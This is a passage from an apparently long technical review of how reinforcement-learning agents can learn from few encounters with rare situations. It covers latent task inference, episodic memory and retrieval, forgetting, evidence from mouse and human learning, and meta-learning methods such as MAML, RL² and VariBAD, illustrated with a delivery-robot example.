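| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.22 | 15 | 136 |

All of this assumes that the true schedule is on the list. In *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) analyse learning as verifying or falsifying hypotheses in a fixed set. If the observations falsify every hypothesis, the set is wrong, and the learner has detected something new.

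Comparing the odds of schedules A and B will not reveal that both are wrong. Suppose the door should be open on 90% of days under one schedule and 10% under the other, and the robot finds it open on five days and locked on five. The odds between A and B are then back to even. But either schedule would produce such a record only about 0.15% of the time, so the robot should conclude that neither is right. Checking how well each schedule fits the record matters most for out-of-design-scope situations, which are likely to be missing from the designers' list.

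### Learning the list of candidates

An agent may start with no list and have to build one from experience. In *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2013) studied an agent that faces a series of tasks, each drawn at random from a small set of kinds. The kinds share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards or in what the actions do. Nobody tells the agent which kind it is facing.

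The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the agent learns every task from scratch, then groups the tasks that behaved alike. In the second, it uses the early steps of each new task to rule out the kinds of task that don't match. Once one kind is left, it pools what it learned from all earlier tasks of that kind.

In the second phase, the list can greatly reduce the number of steps at which the agent acts noticeably worse than the best policy. When the agent learns from scratch, this number grows with S × A. With the list, it grows instead with the number of kinds, C, but the agent needs extra steps, proportional to DC²/Γ², to work out which kind it faces. D is the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, and Γ measures how much the kinds differ.

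The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

1. Every kind turns up with at least some minimum probability.
2. The agent knows an upper limit on the number of kinds.
3. Any two kinds differ by at least a known amount, Γ, for some state and action.
4. The agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average.
5. Each task lasts long enough, which means a number of steps proportional to DSA/Γ², times a logarithm.

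The fourth assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, which Wray and colleagues put second on their list of requirements. The fifth makes the size of the problem matter again, because each task has to be long enough for the agent to try every action in every state several times. That suits a tutoring program that spends months with each student better than it suits a car that spends half a minute behind a tow truck. One of Brunskill and Li's examples is students of a few types.

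The first phase also has to be long, because the agent needs about ln(C/δ)/p tasks to meet every kind with probability 1 − δ, where p is the probability of the rarest kind. Brunskill and Li tested the method on three equally likely versions of a five-by-five grid, with the best reward in a different corner each time. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives a first phase of 13 tasks, each 3,000 steps long. The algorithm did worse than a leading rival during the first phase but earned significantly more total reward over 150 tasks. With 16 equally likely kinds, the first phase would take 93 tasks. If the rarest of the 16 made up only 1% of tasks, it would take 577.

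Shorter encounters make the problem much harder. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, studied latent Markov decision processes, in which nature secretly picks one of M kinds at the start of each episode and the episode may end before the agent can tell which it was. They proved that in the worst case the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows at least as fast as

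(SA/M)^M / ε²

With S × A = 100, the numerator of this fraction is 2,500 for two kinds and 390,625 for four. The worst case resembles a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only under one of the kinds. A wrong sequence earns no reward and doesn't show which part was wrong.

Kwon and colleagues found two ways to avoid this. One is to tell the agent, after each episode, which kind it was. The number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no further assumptions. In practice, an engineer's diagnosis after an incident could provide this information, provided the diagnosis is correct.

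The other way is for the agent to infer the kind from what happened. This requires the kinds to differ by at least some amount, δ, in every state and for every action, and the agent to start with a roughly correct model of each kind. The episodes can then be short relative to the number of states, but the required length grows as 1/δ⁴, so kinds that are half as different need episodes 16 times as long. In simulations with seven kinds, agents that started from a good model did as well as agents that learned the kind after each episode. Agents that started from a poor model settled on a worse policy.

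Under further assumptions, the agent can also learn the starting model, but it needs a lot of data. For a toy problem with three kinds, seven states and two actions, Kwon and colleagues used a million four-step episodes, followed by 5,000 longer ones.

Later work removed the need for the kinds to differ clearly. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that comes within polynomial factors of the 2021 lower bound when the number of kinds is small and fixed. Earlier general methods could need A^H episodes, or about 200 trillion for three actions (A) and 30 steps (H). The new algorithm avoids this, but the number of episodes it needs still rises exponentially with the number of kinds, as the lower bound requires.

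### Discovering states the agent did not know existed

In all the models so far, the agent knows every state it could ever be in. Zhu and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent starts with a partial list of states and adds to it whenever it finds itself somewhere new. With no information about a new state, it gives the state the average value of those it already knows, and then corrects this estimate through experience. They prove that, with high probability, its regret is at most of the order of

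√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

leaving out constants and logarithms. As T grows, this total rises more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. In the long run, then, starting with an incomplete list does not prevent the agent from learning to act well.

The bound isn't useful for a handful of encounters. With H = 12, S = 10 and A = 2, the middle term alone is 414,720, as much as the agent could earn in 34,560 perfect episodes. Even without the constants and logarithms, the whole expression falls below the most the agent could lose only after about 70,000 episodes.

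It also depends on two assumptions that fit rare situations badly. One is that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to every other state. Over 10,000 episodes of 12 steps, with δ = 0.05, that minimum is about 0.34% per step, which is high enough that the agent will probably discover every state within the first √T = 100 episodes. But an agent may work for years without meeting a rare situation.

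The other assumption, which Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, is that an undiscovered state is very probably no better than the average known one. This excludes most pleasant surprises, such as a shortcut through a newly opened door, but allows a new state to be far worse than average. The agent will treat such a state as average until it has experienced the consequences.

### Finding a good response and confirming it

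An agent may find a good response at the first attempt and still have little evidence that it is reliable. If a response fails with probability p, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five clean encounters, the limit p is 45%, so a response that fails almost half the time could still plausibly succeed five times in a row. After ten, it is 26%. Getting below 5% takes 59 clean encounters, and getting below 1% takes 299. These figures assume that the encounters are independent and alike.

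How much confirmation an agent needs depends on how bad a failure would be. The delivery robot can switch to a better entrance after one success, since the worst outcome is another detour. If a failure could injure someone, five encounters without one are not enough to justify removing a safeguard, and when the situation is rare, the other 294 will have to come from simulation or a test track.

Prior knowledge helps here too. Once the robot has identified the building's schedule, it can use everything already known about that schedule, including how often a given response has worked under it. The robot therefore needs the few encounters only to identify which schedule applies.

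### How quickly mice and people learn

Animals learn some complex tasks from a few encounters. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected the cages of 20 mice, one at a time, to a dark maze of tunnels and filmed each mouse for seven hours. The maze branched six times between its entrance and its 64 end points, one of which supplied water. Ten mice were thirsty, and the other ten had water in their cages. The researchers did not train the mice.

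All ten thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds and 17 trips into the maze. The direct route required six correct decisions, each among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would take it once in 729 attempts. The rate of wrong turns fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) over roughly ten rewards, and late in the night about 75% of trips to the water were perfect. In the cost model, this rate of improvement corresponds to r ≈ 0.9, which halves the excess every seven rewards.

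The mice learned the way home even faster. On their first trip deep into the maze, nearly all went to an end point and then walked straight back to the exit, usually by a different route. When the researchers rotated the maze half a turn to mislead any mouse following scent marks, three of the four mice tested still went to the water first.

However, a mouse that had received ten rewards had made many more than ten observations. Mice in the maze made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, and even the thirsty ones spent 84% of their time there exploring. They also had useful habits, such as moving forward instead of turning back and alternating left and right turns. A simulated mouse with only four such habits explored 87% as efficiently as the real ones, compared with 60% for a random walker.

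Later experiments support the idea that much of the learning comes before the reward. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* that mice solved a complex route in a three-dimensional maze within a few rewards. Their modelling suggests that a mouse builds a model of the maze before it finds any reward. The mice in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* also learned the shortest way to shelter while exploring, before anything had threatened them. This suggests that a robot could need fewer encounters later if it explores on quiet days.

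People learn new video games similarly fast. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) had 300 people play games from a set of 90. Most of the games looked simple, but players had to work out the rules. People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions, or a few minutes. The researchers scored efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how few steps it took. By this measure, Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

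In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key that unlocks the exit. The median person solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and did not solve the other three within a million. Tsividis and colleagues point out that the comparison is not meant to be even, because people bring a lifetime of knowledge about objects and goals, while Double DQN starts with none.

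To test whether such knowledge explains the gap, they built some of it into a program called EMPA. The program assumes that a game consists of objects of various types, that things happen when objects touch, and that certain conditions win or lose the game. It tracks which sets of rules fit its observations, and deliberately brings together objects whose interaction it has not yet observed. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, in either direction, on 79 of the 90 games. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with random actions, EMPA failed badly on games that required a long sequence of moves before anything useful happened.

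The locking schedules help explain EMPA's speed. With ten types of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but if every observation could rule out half of the remaining games, 125 observations would be enough. EMPA also received a list of the objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and it described rules in a subset of the language programmers use to write games of this kind. It could therefore largely express the right answer from the start. If the language could not express a game's rules, every hypothesis EMPA considered would be wrong, as with the robot that had five open doors, five locked ones and two wrong schedules.

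## Recognizing a returning situation and recalling what worked

An agent benefits from an earlier encounter only if it notices that the situation is back. The delivery robot may have found a better entrance on Monday, but if it doesn't connect Tuesday's locked door with Monday's, it will take the basement detour again. Using a past encounter takes six steps:

1. Describe the present situation, usually as a list of numbers computed from the sensor data.
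2. Compare this description with the ones in memory.
3. Decide whether the closest stored case is the same situation or the present one is new.
4. Retrieve what the agent did in the stored case and how it turned out.
5. Act on it.
6. Update the memory with the new result.

Whether the robot recognizes a returning situation depends largely on which details its description includes. If the description includes the colour of the van parked outside, the same locked door will look like a new situation every day. If it leaves out public holidays, the robot will treat two situations that need different responses as the same.

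### False matches and missed matches

In a false match, the agent treats a new situation as one it knows and applies the wrong lesson. It may also store the result with the wrong situation and corrupt a lesson that was correct. In a missed match, the agent treats a returning situation as new and has to learn how to handle it from scratch again.

Failing to recognize a returning situation can cancel out the benefit of learning fast. Suppose an agent learns a perfect response in one encounter but recognizes the situation on only 60% of its returns. Over ten returns, it incurs the excess loss g four times on average, plus once for the first encounter, for a total of 5g. An agent that always recognizes the situation but only halves its excess loss each time incurs a total of less than 2g, however many times the situation returns.

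The agent can reduce missed matches by accepting looser matches, but it will then make more false ones. Let p be the probability that the stored case really is the same situation. If reusing the old response gains b when the match is right and loses c when it is wrong, reuse pays when

p > c/(b + c)

If the better entrance saves the robot 8 minutes and a wasted trip there takes 5, the robot should go there whenever p is above 5/13, or about 38%. A car that remembers driving safely past a parked, empty school bus might save half a minute by doing so again. If hitting a child is even 10,000 times as bad as losing that half minute, the car should drive past only if the probability that the situation is the same is above 99.99%.

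### Why repeating one success can beat planning

Lengyel and Dayan (2007), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, argued that acting directly on the memory of a single event can be an agent's best option early on, even though it seems wasteful when the agent could combine statistics from many events. They called this approach episodic control and compared it with two better-known ways of choosing actions.

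A planner learns a model of what each action leads to and searches through possible sequences of actions. A habit learner stores an estimated value for each action, so it can choose without searching, but it needs a lot of experience because it builds its estimates out of other estimates. An episodic controller remembers the states and actions that led to an unusually large reward. Whenever it returns to one of those states, it repeats the actions that followed.

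Planning makes the best use of limited data, but the search takes so much computation that a real brain or computer has to approximate it, which adds errors. These errors do the most harm after only a few trials, when the estimated values of the actions are close together and a small error can reverse their order. Once experience has separated the values, the same error rarely changes the choice.

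Lengyel and Dayan simulated small decision trees with partly random outcomes. The episodic controller did better than an error-prone planner early on, and its lead lasted longer when each step could lead to four different states instead of two. However, Lengyel and Dayan set the size of the planner's errors by hand, and a planner without errors would have done best throughout. The episodic controller also performed poorly in the end, because it kept relying on single outcomes that had happened to be good.

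"Early" is also relative, because Lengyel and Dayan measured experience by how often the agent had sampled every action in every state. In a tree with three possible outcomes per step, sampling everything once takes 16 trials.

### Looking up the nearest cases

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent on this idea. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a it has tried. After each episode, it works backwards through the steps and calculates R, the total discounted reward that followed each one. It then updates the table:

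- If the pair (s, a) is new, Q(s, a) becomes R.
- Otherwise, Q(s, a) becomes the larger of Q(s, a) and R.

Each entry in the table is the best result the agent has had from that action in that state. For a state not in the table, the agent averages the entries of the k most similar states, with k = 11 or 50 in the main experiments. It nearly always picks the action with the highest value.

Because the rule keeps the maximum, an entry's value can never fall. If the robot once got in through a side entrance that somebody had left unlocked by accident, and has found it locked on ten visits since, the table still holds the value from that one success. Blundell and colleagues point out that the rule is unsuitable for worlds with much randomness.

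Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, changed both the update and the lookup. When a state comes up again, its entry moves part of the way towards the new result:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and R combines the rewards of the next 100 steps with an estimate of what comes later. The lookup is now a weighted average in which closer cases count for more. A case at distance d from the present situation has the weight

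w = 1/(d² + 0.001)

A neural network produces the descriptions and gradually learns from the rewards, so that distances come to reflect differences that matter.

Suppose the robot finds the main door locked and considers the side entrance. It describes each situation with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the time of day and one for how crowded the lobby is. It is now midday and the lobby is empty, so the description is (0.5, 0). The robot has tried the side entrance three times:

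| Stored case | Description | Minutes saved | d² | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, empty lobby | (0.7, 0) | 8 | 0.04 | 24.4 | 83% |
| Late afternoon, some people | (0.8, 0.4) | 6 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 14% |
| Midday, packed lobby | (0.5, 1) | −5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3% |

The weighted average is 0.83 × 8 + 0.14 × 6 − 0.03 × 5, or about 7.3 minutes saved. Blundell and colleagues use a plain average, which gives 3 minutes. If the robot expects to save 4 minutes by calling the front desk instead, it will go to the side entrance if it uses the weighted average and call the desk if it uses the plain one. Either way, it stores the result as another case.

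If the description leaves out crowding, that omission alone produces a false match. The midday case becomes an exact match, with d² = 0 and a weight of 1,000. The estimate drops to −4.6 minutes, and the robot avoids an entrance that would have worked well.

The agent also can't tell from the lookup whether a situation is new. If the present situation were equally far from all three cases, the estimate would be 3 minutes whether that distance was small or large. Converting the weights into shares cancels out the distances, which the agent needs for step 3.

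### Early gains and later losses

On 57 Atari video games, Pritzel and colleagues compared their agent with the earlier episodic controller and five agents that learn only by adjusting a neural network. The table gives each agent's median score across the games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| Frames of play | Hours of play | Neural episodic control | Model-free episodic control | Best of the other five |
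|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.6 | 16.7% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 million | 19 | 36.0% | 26.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 million | 46 | 54.6% | 45.4% | 22.4% |
| 20 million | 93 | 72.0% | 55.9% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 185 | 83.3% | 61.9% | 89.0% |

A network-based agent overtook both episodic methods in median score between 20 and 40 million frames. In mean score, which a few very high scores can dominate, three of the five network-based agents were ahead of both methods by 20 million frames, and all five were ahead by 40 million. Blundell and colleagues suggest two reasons for similar results in their own tests. As the agent improves, its games last longer, so each one contains a smaller proportion of new experience. Networks can also apply what they learn to states that don't resemble any stored case.

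Recognition is unusually easy in Atari games because they are deterministic. In the five games that Blundell and colleagues examined, between 10% and 60% of the state–action pairs exactly matched one in the table. They therefore also tested their episodic controller in three-dimensional mazes, where fewer than 0.1% matched. In one maze with four ends, the agent had to follow coloured signs to an apple and avoid lemons at the other three. The episodic controller learned to earn a positive score after 20 to 30 million frames, while the network-based agent never averaged above zero. The episodic controller could use the few episodes in which it happened to reach a reward, whereas such episodes hardly changed the network-based agent.

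These agents learn faster than other deep reinforcement learning agents, but not from a handful of encounters. After 4.6 hours, which is a lot of practice at one video game, their median score was still only a sixth of a human player's.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the case for a separate store

An ordinary neural network could in principle learn from a single encounter if it changed its weights, the numbers that determine its output, by a large enough amount. But the same weights produce its responses to every situation, so a large change made for one situation can ruin its responses to others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Pritzel and colleagues give it as one reason deep reinforcement learning is slow, since networks have to learn in small steps to avoid it.

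Small learning steps don't protect what a network has learned about a rare situation for long, because the agent keeps learning about other things between encounters. Adding a row to a table leaves the existing rows unchanged, so an agent can use a table for fast learning while a network slowly learns more general patterns. *Model-Free Episodic Control* compares this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores individual events quickly and the cortex gradually extracts regularities.

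Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, measured how much agents forgot over a series of tasks. Their method keeps one fixed network and learns a separate mask for each task, which switches off some of the network's connections. Each new task starts with a fresh mask. Once the agent has enough experience to compare the task with earlier ones, it combines the new mask with those of the most similar tasks, and it revises this selection as training continues. On a series of decision-tree problems, the agent forgot nothing. A method that trains a shared network and replays old experience to it learned slightly better (0.96 against 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its forgetting score was 0.54.

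The same study shows how much false matches can harm learning. On a series of grid-world tasks, agents using two rival methods for reusing old policies learned new tasks less well than an agent starting from scratch (negative forward transfer). Nath and colleagues gave their agents at least 51,200 steps per task and told them when each task began and ended, so their results concern forgetting and reuse more than learning from a few encounters.

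A separate store eventually fills up, and the usual rules for making room are badly suited to rare situations. Blundell and colleagues' agent deletes its least recently updated entry. Pritzel and colleagues' agent holds 500,000 entries per action and overwrites the entry that least recently appeared as a neighbour. A car that made ten decisions a second, spread evenly over ten actions, would fill this second kind of memory in about 139 hours of driving. After that, it would overwrite the entries that had gone unused the longest, including the lesson from a situation that arises once a year.

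### Restoring what a fast learner had worked out

Meta-learning produces agents that pick up new tasks quickly. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, pointed out that these agents forget each task when the next one begins, so they have to explore again when a task returns.

Their agent is built on an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a list of numbers, its cell state, from one step to the next. While the agent explores a task, the cell state holds what it has found out so far. The standard version resets the cell state when the task ends. Ritter and colleagues instead save it in a memory, together with a cue that identifies the task. When the agent sees a cue, it retrieves the cell state stored with the most similar one and adds it to the current state:

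new state = i × new input + f × previous state + r × retrieved state

At every step, the network calculates the gates i, f and r, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each component gets through. If r is close to 0, the memory has almost no effect. The addition works because the retrieved numbers encode information in the same way as the ones already in the cell state. When the researchers fed in the retrieved state as an extra input instead, performance fell to chance.

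The researchers tested the agent on a game with ten levers, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%. A barcode identified each version of the game, and the agent had ten pulls. After each of ten barcodes had come up ten times, the researchers cleared the memory and reassigned the winning levers so that the agent couldn't memorize them in its weights. An agent that starts afresh makes at least 4.5 wrong pulls on average before it first tries the winning lever. It therefore loses 3.6 of the 9 payouts it could expect from pulling the best lever ten times. An agent that remembers the barcode and its winning lever can avoid this loss. The agent with the memory earned far more than the standard agent, even when the standard agent also received the barcode as an input.

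Real situations seldom look exactly the same twice, so the researchers replaced the barcodes with handwritten characters, drawn differently each time. When the agent first encountered a character, its regret was similar to that of standard algorithms for such games. Its regret was much lower on the second encounter and continued to fall on later ones. The network's weights were frozen during this test, so the improvement must have come from the memory, and the agent without a memory didn't improve.

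In another version, each lever had its own cue, and the two levers paired together changed from game to game. A retrieved memory therefore described one lever that was probably absent from the current game, and the lever that was still present might have changed sides. The agent still improved with each encounter, so it had learned to pick out the relevant part of a memory.

In a maze of 16 squares with a hidden goal, the agent searched for the goal on its first encounter. In the recorded examples of its second encounter, it went straight to the goal by one of the shortest routes.

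The last task tested whether the agent could use a remembered reward to plan, rather than just repeat its earlier choice. Each of two first choices usually led to a different state, but sometimes led to the other one. A cue indicated that the agent would receive the same reward as in a particular earlier game if it reached the same state again. If that reward was good, the agent should make the choice most likely to lead back to that state, even if it had arrived there by luck after the opposite choice. The agent learned to reason this way, as people do in the same experiment.

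This comes close to meeting requirement 8, but Ritter and colleagues made the recognition step easy. The cues were always visible and separate from the rest of the input, the network that recognized the characters had been trained in advance, and the agent knew when each task began and ended. Outside such experiments, a locked door comes with no identifying cue, and a car gets no signal that an encounter has started.

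### How people infer which situation they are in

People usually have to work out for themselves whether a situation is familiar. *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) proposes the COIN (short for contextual inference) model of how they do this when learning movements. In the model, a person keeps a separate memory for each known context, such as lifting a full cup or an empty one. They continually estimate the probability that each context is the current one, and always reserve some probability for a new context.

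The robot could use the same calculation. Suppose it gives locking schedule A a 60% chance of being in force, schedule B 30%, and an unknown schedule 10%. It then observes a pattern of open and locked doors that has a 2% probability under A, 5% under B and a guessed 30% under an unknown schedule. Multiplying each schedule's chance by the probability of the pattern under it gives 0.012, 0.015 and 0.030. Dividing these by their total gives updated chances of 21%, 26% and 53%. An unknown schedule is now the most likely, so the robot should start a new record, which the nearest-case lookup has no option to do.

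In COIN, a person can also draw on several memories at once. Their movement is an average of the movements learned in each context, weighted by the probability that each context is the current one. Afterwards, the person updates each memory in proportion to the probability that it was the right one, so a doubtful match changes an old memory only a little. In an experiment with 24 people, Heald and colleagues paired the visual cue for one context with the force from another. As the model predicts, people updated the memory by an intermediate amount.

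Another 16 people reached for a target while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hand sideways. Over 125 trials, they learned to compensate. Then the handle pushed the other way for 15 trials, and their compensation fell almost to zero. During the next 150 trials, the handle moved along a fixed channel while the researchers measured how hard people pressed against the channel's sides. The original compensation partly came back by itself. For half the participants, the researchers replaced two of the early channel trials with trials that used the original push. In this group, the compensation came back strongly and lasted for the rest of the experiment.

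Heald and colleagues propose that the two trials convinced people that the old context was back, so they used a memory they had never lost. Their model explains savings, the finding that people adapt faster to a disturbance the second time, in the same way. It matched the data better than a model with one fast and one slow memory for six of the eight people in each group. According to *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects*, however, people return to a deliberate strategy faster on a second encounter, but their automatic adaptation becomes weaker.

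Two features of the model would cause problems in other settings. It creates a new memory after an abrupt change, but a gradual change can go undetected and alter an existing memory instead. It also averages the outputs of its memories, which works for forces on a handle but not for choices between distinct options. If a car had one memory of passing an obstacle on the left and another of passing it on the right, averaging the two would steer the car into the obstacle.

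*SPIRE* (Jia, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar kind of inference into a controller for simulated movement tasks. The controller has six memory slots and tracks how well each one predicts the results of the controller's actions. If the predictions go wrong, or if different situations look identical at the start, it makes small test movements in opposite directions for up to 24 steps and observes the effect. It then keeps the current memory, switches to an old one or opens a new one. On a task that combined two tasks it had already learned, it needed about 40% fewer interactions than a controller starting from scratch. Test movements are a good way to avoid both false and missed matches if the agent can make them safely.

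### Retrieval in language-model agents

Recent agents often use a large language model in place of a table of values. The agent stores records of whole tasks as text and pastes the most relevant ones into the model's input. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, using small models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of school science tasks. With four retrieved records, one model's success rate rose from 4.5% to 64.2% on ALFWorld and from 10.4% to about 35% on ScienceWorld.

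The gain depended on finding a good match. The researchers set aside some types of ALFWorld task as "hard". Without a memory, the model solved none of them. It solved 63% when the memory contained records of the same types of task, but only 7% when it contained only the other types. When the memory contained all types, searching it again at every step reduced success on the hard tasks from 65% to 56%. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that constantly replacing the examples removes the records on which the model based its earlier actions.

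Models also get better at using memories when they are trained with them. Ferraz and colleagues trained the same model on the easier types of task and tested it on the hard ones. It solved 34% of them without a memory and 67% with one. When they included retrieved records in the training as well, it solved 88.5%.

Other recent work tries to improve individual steps. *MemRL* (2026) chooses memories by their likely usefulness instead of by similarity alone. *MemHarness* (2026) trains a model to criticize an old experience and rewrite it to fit the present state before acting, which helps filter out false matches. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to add meaning to state descriptions. In robot learning, *Learning From Failures* (2026) still describes efficient retrieval as a key bottleneck.

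The large gains on ALFWorld came mostly from a scripted expert's records, so they show how well a model can use experience that isn't its own. Ferraz and colleagues also ran a test closer to requirement 8. A model tried each hard task twice and could consult its own first attempt during the second. On ALFWorld, all 61 first attempts had failed, yet the model trained with retrieval did substantially better the second time. On ScienceWorld, consulting the first attempt made it do worse. On both benchmarks, the second attempt came directly after the first, and the memory contained only first attempts at tasks of the same kinds, so the model hardly had to recognize that a situation had returned.

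## Training agents in advance to learn quickly

The lever-pulling agent could make good use of its memories because its network had already been trained on many other games. This kind of preparation is called meta-reinforcement learning, and it consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent improves at one task over a few episodes. In the outer loop, an algorithm measures how well the agent did this across many tasks and adjusts the agent so that it improves faster on later ones.

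After deployment, usually only the inner loop runs. In the cost model, the developers incur most of L in advance and spread it over every situation the agent later learns quickly. This suits rare situations, which are seldom worth learning about separately.

### Finding weights that need only a few updates

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) presents MAML, a method whose inner loop learns each task by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The outer loop searches for starting weights from which gradient descent learns each task quickly.

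Let θ be the starting weights and Lᵢ(θ) the loss on task i, which in reinforcement learning is the expected total reward with its sign reversed. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) shows how small changes in the weights affect the loss. In the inner loop, the agent takes a step of size α that reduces the loss on its current task:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then changes the starting weights, with step size β:

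θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The outer loop adjusts θ but measures the loss at θ′ᵢ, after the agent has learned. A starting point can therefore be good even if the agent performs badly there, as long as one update makes it perform well.

Suppose a delivery robot has to learn only how many minutes to wait at a locked door before leaving. The best wait is 2 minutes in half of all buildings and 10 minutes in the rest. If the loss is the squared error and α = 0.25, one update moves the robot halfway to the best wait. Starting from 2 minutes, it ends up at 2 in one kind of building and 6 in the other, with losses of 0 and 16. Starting from 6, it ends up at 4 and 8, with a loss of 4 each time. The outer loop therefore moves the start towards 6 minutes, even though 6 is not the best wait in either kind of building. In a neural network, the outer loop can also search for weights at which a small change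 has a large and useful effect.

The agent estimates the gradient from K rollouts, which are complete episodes under its current policy. It then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A single episode gives a noisy estimate of which actions mattered, so K can't be very small. Each update changes the policy, so the next update needs K new rollouts.

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on simulated animals that had to run at a speed or in a direction that differed from task to task. The agents used 20 episodes per update, or 40 in one of the tests, and performed well after two or three updates, for a total of 40 to 120 episodes. Agents that had practised all the tasks beforehand without the outer loop adapted much more slowly and sometimes did worse than agents with random starting weights.

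MAML needs far less data to classify images than to learn from episodes of trial and error. After seeing one example of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, it identified new examples correctly 98.7% of the time. A labelled image gives the learner the right answer, whereas an episode gives it only a score for what it tried.

### Networks whose memory does the learning

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) removed gradient descent from the inner loop. Their agent is a recurrent neural network, like the LSTM in the lever-pulling agent. At each step it receives the current state, its previous action, the resulting reward and a signal showing whether the episode has ended. Its hidden state, the counterpart of the LSTM's cell state, carries over between episodes and resets only when the task changes.

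The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all episodes of a task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this gives the agent an implicit reason to explore early, since what it finds can raise its reward in every later episode. After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent learns by updating its hidden state.

In games with levers of unknown payout, the trained network matched strategies mathematicians had designed for such games. With five levers and ten pulls, it averaged 6.7 payouts, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it did worse, averaging 439 payouts to the index's 464. A network of the same design matched the index when the researchers trained it to imitate the index, so the weakness was in the outer loop's training, not the network's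 capacity.

Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in random mazes, using only the view in front of it. It practised on 5×5 mazes with two attempts at each. The researchers then gave it five attempts at new mazes, including larger ones. The table shows the average number of steps in successful attempts, for the best of several training runs.

| Attempt | 5×5 mazes | 9×9 mazes |
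|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

The agent improved only on its second attempt. Training had never included a third, so the agent was not rewarded for learning to use one. Its learning was also less reliable in larger mazes, where the second attempt was no longer than the first 71% of the time, compared with 92% in small ones. Occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

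### Inferring the task and acting on the uncertainty

A third design represents the agent's belief about its task explicitly. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, combined three networks:

1. An encoder reads everything that has happened in the task so far. It outputs a belief, in the form of a mean and a variance for each number in a short list, m, that describes the task.
2. A decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole task, including steps the agent has not yet reached.
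3. A policy chooses an action based on the current state and the belief, including how uncertain the belief is.

Training maximises the expected reward and, at each step, the quantity

E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(current belief ‖ previous belief)

where τ is the full sequence of states and rewards. The first term is high when the decoder predicts that sequence well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved, so it discourages changes that don't improve the predictions. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder, and its weights stay fixed.

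Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate the method with a 5×5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must find a hidden goal, which is never right next to the start. It has 15 steps per attempt, and receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Suppose 21 cells could contain the goal, and it is in the top right corner. A systematic search might go as follows.

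| Attempt | What the agent does | Possible cells left | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks 14 of the possible cells and finds nothing | 7 | −1.5 | 8.8 |
| 2 | Searches the rest, reaches the goal at step 10 and stays there | 1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | Walks straight to the goal in 8 steps | 1 | 7.3 | 0 |

The probability that the goal is in any given remaining cell rises from 5% to 14% after the first attempt, and the second attempt reveals where it is. VariBAD learned to search in much the same way. Averaged over all goal positions, it did as well from the third attempt onward as an agent that knew where the goal was.

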